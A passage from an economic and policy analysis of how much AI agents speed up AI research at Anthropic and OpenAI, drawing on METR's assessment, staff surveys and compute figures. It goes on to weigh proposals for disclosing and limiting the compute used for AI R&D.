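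The 36% figure assumes that Anthropic could have bought K times the compute at a constant price. In practice, extra chips tend to cost more than the ones a company already has. The table shows the results if the marginal cost of compute, the price of one more unit, rises as the company buys more, with Tadepalli's other assumptions unchanged.

| Rise in marginal cost for each 1% more compute | Compute bought when researchers become twice as productive | Share from AI | Share from compute |
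|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 times | 44% | 36% |
| 0.5% | 1.4 times | 56% | 24% |
| 1% | 1.3 times | 62% | 18% |
| No more compute at any price | 1.0 times | 80% | 0% |

Anthropic's marginal cost was clearly above its average cost in 2026, because it paid extra for short-term compute and lost sales with every chip it moved to research. If customers will pay more for better models, the cost in lost sales rises along with the researchers' productivity. These facts fit the middle rows better than the first, but they do not show how steeply Anthropic's costs rose.

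Adding compute in response also takes time. The agents became important to Anthropic's research mainly in 2026, so many of the chips it would have wanted by October could not have arrived by then. It could have moved existing chips from customers to research more quickly. Research's share of its compute spending rose from about 52% in the first half of 2025 to at least 66% a year later, which gave research about 27% more compute than it would have had under the old split.

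Suppose AI's effect on research caused that entire shift and had no other effect on how much compute Anthropic bought. In the Cobb-Douglas function, 27% more compute makes progress 1.27^0.45 times as fast, or about 11% faster, which is about 16% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Subtracting those 16 points from METR's 80 leaves 64 attributed to AI, more than Tadepalli's 44. Anthropic may have had other reasons for the shift, in which case the part attributed to AI would be larger.

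Revenue growth also makes the agents' effect harder to isolate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and points out that more revenue pays for more compute. Anthropic would have bought many of its new chips with that money even if its own researchers had never used an agent. But if agents helped make the models that customers pay for, Anthropic would have earned less and bought fewer chips without them.

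METR's finding on training compute also suggests a smaller response than Tadepalli assumed. If Anthropic had raised all its R&D compute by 74% above its old path, its training runs would probably have grown faster than before, but they did not. It could have given all the extra chips to experiments, which METR's public findings do not rule out. Compute's share of the acceleration in October 2026 seems more likely to be about 15% to 25% than 36%, and it could grow as chips Anthropic has already ordered arrive.

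All these calculations use a labour exponent of 0.55. With Ho and Whitfill's 0.33 and a full response of compute, the same 80% would split into 26% from AI and 54% from compute. Estimates of AI's contribution therefore differ mostly because of the old disagreement about how much labour matters relative to experiments.

### Anthropic's lower estimates

Before METR published its assessment, Anthropic had given more cautious figures in public. Its August 2026 risk report described a significant speedup of its research from AI, but less than a doubling. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and a statement that the true factor might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by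 a factor of 1.97.

METR thought the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

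In September, Anthropic concluded that it had not seen a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi.

| Estimate | What it measures | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Effect of AI on research | Below 2 |
| Anthropic's private risk report, August | Effect of AI on research | Just below 2 |
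| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | Speedup | At least 1.5 |
| METR, index scores since October 2025 | Progress from all causes | 1.9 |
| METR, overall judgement for October | Progress from all causes | About 2 |
| The same judgement, with 80% from AI | Progress that needed AI | About 1.7 to 1.8 |

Anthropic's September conclusion is consistent with METR's central estimates. Anthropic asked whether AI alone had doubled its pace of progress, while METR's doubling includes every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of METR's increase, its contribution is a factor of 1.8 if the causes add, or 1.7 if they multiply, both below 2. For AI's contribution to reach 2, the total acceleration would have to be about 2.25, or 2.4 if the causes multiply. Both totals are well within the range that METR considers possible. Anthropic also required the acceleration to be sustained, while the newest models in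 METR's data finished training only weeks before the assessment ended.

AI's effect would be further below the threshold if it were measured with compute held on its old path. Under Tadepalli's full response, it would be 1.36. The company could then honestly report either 1.36 or 1.74 as the effect of AI on its research, so a threshold of this kind means little unless the company also states what it holds fixed.

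ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made in reply on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details could show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its safety thresholds.

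### Why staff report much larger gains

In October, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that.

The figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's more formal surveys in a review of the company's February risk report. It said that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that earlier research had shown people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

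Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it would not mean that Anthropic's models improved 12 times as fast, because faster staff still share the same experiment compute and part of AI progress comes from larger training runs rather than better research. The table uses Greenblatt's assumptions of a labour exponent of 0.55 and two-thirds of progress coming from software. It assumes no change in experiment compute or in how fast training runs grow.

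| Gain in staff speed | Software progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 times | 2.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.9 times |

A fourfold gain in research labour, roughly what Anthropic's staff had reported earlier in 2026, gives about 2.1 times the software progress and 1.8 times the overall progress. The overall figure is close to the effect METR attributes to AI. A twelvefold gain gives 2.9 times the overall progress, near the top of METR's range. A true twelvefold gain would be consistent with an AI effect of 1.8 only if the labour exponent were about 0.32, which Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible.

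The dates don't match exactly either. The polls describe work done in October 2026, while the index measures models that staff had developed over the previous year, so part of any gain from the newest model would appear only in later models.

Staff may also report large speedups partly because they count experiments of little value. One researcher told METR that before AI, coding up an idea could take a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone, and that they now try many more ideas. Suppose someone used to spend a week on five valuable experiments and now runs those five plus 40 that would not have been worth doing by hand. Doing all 45 without AI would have taken nine weeks, so the person can truthfully report working nine times as fast. But the value of the week's research has risen by much less, because the 40 extra experiments were the least valuable. METR (2026) therefore asked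 AI users in its survey separately how much faster they worked and how much more value they produced.

### Code and the rest of the work

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used Anthropic's published figures for the second quarter to model what the growth in code implied about research as a whole. AI was speeding up coding far more than the rest of a researcher's job. The model and its conclusion were his own, and others at METR disagreed with them.

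If other work is a strict bottleneck, every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of reading, planning and discussion. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on the other work. Even if coding then takes no time, they can finish only twice as much research, because the other work takes as long as before. They also need only twice as much code, so, as one reader of the note worked out, the company's code output would more than double only if researchers wrote code they didn't need.

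One possible explanation for a larger rise in code output is that researchers have found ways to use code in place of other work, for instance by testing five designs instead of debating which one to build. In that case, the gain in research can be more than twofold. With equal weights on code and other work in a Cobb-Douglas function, four times the code doubles research labour, and eight times the code raises it 2.8-fold.

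The other possibility is that the additional code is worth less. Another reader said their own team could now test more product ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before. The volume of code looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't set a firm lower limit on the gain in research.

### What "leading" 26% of research means

Anthropic has also measured the share of its research work that Claude does, rather than how much faster people work. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D in August, up from almost nothing at the start of the year (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Claude counts as leading a task if it can complete most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises.

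Anthropic based the measure on a scale of automation levels developed by Epoch AI. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* adds that Claude did at least large parts of the work, under close human direction, in more than 90% of the company's research, including the 26%. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the research that Anthropic measured.

If the percentages refer to the time that tasks would take people without AI, the 26% that Claude leads implies a speedup of at most about 1.35 times. Staff would reach that limit if those tasks now took no human time and nothing else had changed, because they could finish the same work in 74% of the time. Supervision would lower the speedup a little.

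The roughly 64% of work that Claude does under close direction matters more. If AI lets people do that part in half the time, the total time falls to 42% of what it was, and staff become 2.4 times as fast. If they can do it in a quarter of the time, the total falls to 26%, and they become 3.8 times as fast. Readers can therefore infer little about research speed from a published percentage of tasks that Claude leads, unless the company also measures how much time people save on the tasks they share with it.

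If the remaining 10% of the work takes as long as before, people cannot do the same mix of work more than about 10 times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. The twelvefold gain in the October polls exceeds that limit. Claude may have taken over more of the work between August and October, or staff may have been thinking of a new mix of tasks that includes much more of what AI does well. The second explanation fits the researcher who now runs experiments that people used to skip.

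### OpenAI's experiments and its survey

The closest thing to a measure of research output that OpenAI has published is the 1.6-fold rise in experiments per experimenter. It has published nothing like the index scores that METR saw at Anthropic.

OpenAI warned against crediting that rise to agents alone, and the growth in its compute could explain all of it. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year, which means it grows 1.6-fold in about five months. If the number of experimenters and the size of a typical experiment stay the same, that growth would raise experiments per person 1.6-fold with no help from agents.

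Experiments also differ in how much researchers learn from them. An agent might run ten experiments to test ten values of one setting, where a person would have run two and learned almost as much. An agent that stops bad runs early or predicts their results could speed up research even as the number of experiments falls. Readers can't infer much about progress from that number unless OpenAI also reports what the experiments achieved, such as how much less compute its new methods needed to reach a fixed score.

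Its staff survey suggests a smaller gain than Anthropic's polls. With a labour exponent of 0.55, the 30% of team compute that the median respondent would have traded for agents is worth about as much as making staff 1.34 times as fast:

0.7^0.45 × 1.34^0.55 ≈ 1

If the agents had made OpenAI's staff four times as fast, it would have been a fair trade for the staff to give up about 82% of their compute in exchange for the agents. If the agents had made them 12 times as fast, the fair share would have been 95%. Hardly anyone who depends on experiments would accept such a trade, which suggests that people who report very large gains do not expect their research to advance in proportion.

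Anthropic and OpenAI asked different people different questions, so some of the gap may reflect real differences between the companies. OpenAI's respondents may also have been reluctant to give up compute that they could not easily get back. But people who are asked about a trade have to compare agents with something else they need, while people who are asked about speed are free to consider only the tasks in which agents help most.

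## Disclosing and limiting the compute that agents use

OpenAI could replace the rough estimate that agents use 2.6% of its R&D compute with an accurate figure from its own job logs. If it published the figure regularly, outsiders would have better evidence on how easily labour can replace experiments. Governments that wanted to slow AI development by limiting research compute would need the same data to enforce the limit.

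### What companies publish now

AI companies generally disclose less than they used to. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several of the largest models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now come without parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times. Outsiders can still estimate the compute for a final training run, but that estimate doesn't cover agents or experiments. Anthropic's prospectus gave the company's total spending on compute without separating agents from other research.

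Anthropic disclosed a little more on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper proposed that the public should be able to track how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the agents, and how companies allocate compute. It gave compute figures for one sample week, 13 to 20 July. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety work took about 6% of the compute for all AI R&D that week and about 12% of the compute for R&D done by AI.

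Safety work included alignment (making models act as people intend), interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted compute as capabilities work when it served safety and capabilities equally.

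The second figure, 12%, is the part of AI-driven research that went to safety. Neither figure is the agents' share of R&D compute, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) mistakenly reported that AI-driven research made up 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute.

Together, the two figures do limit how large the share of AI-driven research can be. Suppose it uses a fraction a of R&D compute, and safety takes a fraction h of the compute for all other research:

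0.12a + h(1 − a) = 0.06

AI-driven research accounts for at most about 50% of research compute, since safety's share of the other research compute can't be negative. If that safety share is 3%, AI-driven research accounts for 33%, and if it is 5%, 14%. The agents themselves would use less than this if AI-driven research includes the experiments they launch.

The share of R&D compute used for safety is also a poor measure of safety effort. Anthropic cautions, according to Infobae, that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models. Suppose safety research uses 6 of a company's 100 units of R&D compute, and the company then adds a training run that needs 50 more. The safety share drops to 4%, though the safety teams are doing the same work as before. One week of data isn't enough to tell whether such a change affected Anthropic's figures. Anthropic plans to publish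 its measurements regularly and to let outside evaluators monitor them.

### The capital share of research spending

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen measures of how far companies have automated AI research and what effects this has. Most concern tests of AI systems, staff and oversight, but two concern compute.

Companies could disclose how they divide their compute among training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and inference for customers. If internal inference grows faster than inference for customers, the company is probably automating more of its research, whereas equal growth may only mean that the company is getting bigger. Cheaper inference or a change in customer demand can also affect the figures, and companies may define these categories differently.

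The other is the capital share:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100%

Total spending includes pay and other costs as well as compute. As AI takes over work that people used to do, the capital share should rise. Chan and colleagues consider this share easy to calculate, because companies already track R&D spending for budgets and taxes. Disclosing it would also reveal less to competitors than a full breakdown of compute. But they warn that the share can rise for other reasons, such as bigger training runs, more expensive chips or waste.

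These other reasons could easily hide the effect of automation. Take a company that spends $33 billion a year on R&D compute, as OpenAI might, and $2 billion on research staff, an invented figure:

| Change | Capital share afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| Agents replace half the staff, and the saved pay goes on chips | 97.1% |
| The compute budget triples, and staff work as before | 98.0% |
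| A tenth of the chips move from experiments to agents | 94.3% |

Tripling the compute budget raises the capital share more than replacing half the staff does. Moving chips from experiments to agents doesn't change the share, because both uses count as capital. A rise in the share shows that the company spends more on chips relative to people, but determining whether agents use those chips also requires the compute breakdown.

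The capital share could also stay flat while automation advances. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable until AI can do everything, so a company might keep hiring even as its agents take over more tasks.

They acknowledge that outsiders would have trouble checking the figures, since companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. Because a compute breakdown is commercially sensitive, they suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry totals. This would protect trade secrets, but the public couldn't tell from the totals if one company's agents were far ahead of the rest.

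### Dean and Larsen's compute accounts

The compute accounts that Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026 are meant to support a real slowdown, so they go further than measurement.

After logging all its jobs, a company would add an estimate of its idle chips, such as spares and racks not yet in service. AI systems and people would then classify each job as capabilities work or other work. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work as anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also serves safety. This covers training, data generation, experiments on algorithms and the agents that work on any of them.

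Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the share of compute that went to each kind of work, with an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that are not capabilities research, picked at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. An independent auditor would check the accounts.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel that punishes false statements. They would start with the safety frameworks required by SB 53, California's law on large AI developers, and move to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible. Anthropic already has a channel of the financial kind, since it has filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, mentions. (He is the blogger thezvi.)

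The main weakness is misclassification, because a company under a limit gains by labelling capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown, but they argue that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, a company limited to using 20% for capabilities research could be using 26%, which is 30% more than allowed.

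To slow development, companies would move chips from research to serving customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities R&D falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and 51% ends up serving customers. The company keeps all its chips and earns money from more of them. A company with more demand than it can meet, as Anthropic had in 2026, could sell much of the extra capacity immediately.

### What such a cut does to research

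Going from 66% to 20% leaves the company with about 30% of its former R&D compute. How much that slows research depends on who supplies the labour. Suppose the cut falls equally on agents and experiments, the labour exponent α is 0.55, and labour and experiments combine as in the Cobb-Douglas function:

people supply all the labour: 0.30^0.45 ≈ 0.58

people and agents supply half each: 0.65^0.55 × 0.30^0.45 ≈ 0.46

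agents supply all the labour: 0.30^0.55 × 0.30^0.45 = 0.30

A 70% cut in compute leaves 58% of the research input when people do the research, because it shrinks only their experiments. When agents do the research, the cut also removes 70% of the labour, so 30% of the input remains. The same limit therefore slows a company more as it automates more of its research.

The 30% is also more certain than the 58%. When labour and experiments shrink by the same factor, the research input shrinks by that factor too, whatever the values of α and σ (the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute). With human labour, the share of the input that remains depends on these values. It would be 45% at Ho and Whitfill's α of 0.33. With a weight of 0.55 on labour, it would be 49% if σ is 0.5 and 63% if σ is 2.

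Software progress falls by somewhat less than the research input, because a smaller effort also duplicates less work. With a parallelisation penalty λ of 0.8, progress continues at 65% of its previous pace if humans do the research and 38% if agents do. The smaller R&D compute budget also has to cover final training runs, so new models would be smaller or arrive less often. If Tadepalli is right that nearly half of the gain METR credited to AI came from extra chips, a limit on R&D compute would directly stop that part of the acceleration.

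*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, proposes a much deeper cut. It would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The project's forecasters assume that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, making the effective share 10%. Cutting the share from 66% to 10% would reduce research input to 43% of its starting level if humans do the labour and to 15% if agents do. They also assume that the limit starts once AI can fully automate software engineering, so the result should be closer to 15%.

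### Limiting agents or experiments alone

A government could also limit only one of the two inputs. EconoTimes reports that the options Anthropic discussed included a cap on the compute available to research agents. The table shows how much research input remains if a company has to cut agents, experiments or both to 30% of their current compute and can't use the freed chips for other research.

| Who supplies the labour | Only agents cut | Only experiments cut | Both cut |
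|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| Half people, half agents | 79% | 58% | 46% |
| Agents | 52% | 58% | 30% |

While people do most of the work, limiting agents has little effect, but limiting experiments has a large one. Once agents do all the work, the two limits have similar effects if σ is 1. If σ is below 1 and agent labour is already plentiful, the company can lose most of its agents and still lose relatively little research input. For example, if σ is 0.5 and abundant labour has lowered α to 0.1, cutting the agents by 70% would leave 81% of the research input, while the same cut to experiments would leave only 32%.

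The effect of a limit also depends on how the company responds. If its experiments were limited, it could use the idle chips to run agents, which might plan the remaining experiments better. A limit on agents would leave it few chips to reassign. At OpenAI, a 70% cut in the compute that agents use would free less than 2% of R&D compute under the middle assumptions for October 2026. The company would therefore give up little compute, but customers would get almost no extra.

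Enforcing a limit on agents would also require auditors to separate researcher agents from the rest of internal inference. A limit on total compute for capabilities R&D avoids that problem and lets the company choose how much of it to use for agents.

Chip time is also an imperfect measure of what agents can do, because a better model does more research in the same number of hours. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests another kind of limit, under which companies could use models for AI research only if those models had finished training at least nine months earlier. In the growth equation, if software efficiency doubles every six months, agents nine months behind would run on software about 35% as efficient as the best. With α at 0.55 and λ at 0.8, progress would be about 37% slower if agents did all the labour. If efficiency doubled every month, the agents' software would be 1/512 as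 efficient as the best, and progress would be about 94% slower.

This rule would therefore have little effect in a slow takeoff and a very large effect in a fast one. The AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt a fast takeoff might accept it for that reason. Customers would also get new models before the company could use them for research, which reverses the usual order. But auditors would have to decide which uses of newer models count as research, and exceptions for testing and monitoring would make the rule more complicated.

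### Efficiency gains and growing budgets

A limit set as a percentage of compute allows more R&D compute as the company buys chips. If total compute triples every year, as OpenAI's spending has, a company that cuts R&D's share from 66% to 20% would be back to its original amount of R&D compute after 13 months, though it would still have 70% less than without the limit. If the feedback loop can't sustain itself (αr below 1) and chips keep growing at the same rate, the company's software would eventually be about 13 months behind where it would have been without the limit. Extra sales to customers could shorten that delay by paying for more chips.

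Limiting a company to a fixed number of chips would be stricter, but better software would still weaken the limit. To make up for a 70% cut, agents and experiments together would have to become about 3.3 times as efficient. If software efficiency doubled every six months before the cut, and the cut slowed this to 38% of the old pace, the company would recover its former research capacity in about 27 months. Progress would still be slower than before the cut, because the remaining improvements would be harder to find.

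If the loop can sustain itself, a fixed limit slows it but doesn't stop it. At 38% of the pace, every stage takes about 2.6 times as long, so a ten-month stage takes 26 months and a later one-month stage takes less than three. Most of the extra time therefore comes early. The AI Futures Project criticizes its own proposal for this, because it considers the later stages more dangerous and would prefer to gain time there.

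One response is to limit results instead of chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers this measure to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. But perplexity covers only pre-training. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, are nearly level on OpenAI's graph; so a limit on perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

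Chips that a company moves to serving customers can also be moved back to research. If agents supplied all the labour, a company that raised research's share of its compute from 20% back to 66% would more than triple its research input as soon as it had moved the chips. The AI Futures Project similarly warns that if an international agreement collapsed, the compute it had kept out of research could lead to a very fast takeoff.

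### Safety research and rival developers

Any limit that exempts safety research needs a definition of it, and the current definitions conflict. Suppose 6% of a company's R&D compute goes to projects that are mainly about safety, and two-thirds of that also makes models slightly more capable. The company could report the full 6% as safety research under Anthropic's rule, which reclassifies work as capabilities research only when it serves safety and capabilities equally. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, it would report only the 2% that doesn't make models more capable.

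The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and doubts that a regulator could separate them. It proposes making companies publish the code and results of the research they count as safety work. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then pay for the work and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best code and methods out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their newest models. The group would therefore start by requiring companies to spend about 5% of their compute on safety research, and raise the requirement if the research proved useful.

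A limit is also less effective if other developers don't follow it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. So rules for those five would have left most AI chips uncovered, though those chips had many owners, few of whom could have trained a leading model.

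China is the usual example of a rival that might not join. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped entirely, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. On that estimate, a purely domestic slowdown could last about a year before the United States lost its lead.

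In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the costs, and want to avoid rules that put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. They would first decide how much risk from automated research is too much, and move resources away from the riskiest work only if a company crosses that threshold. For now, they recommend that the government learn more about how companies automate their research and develop ways to verify an agreement between countries that don't trust each other.
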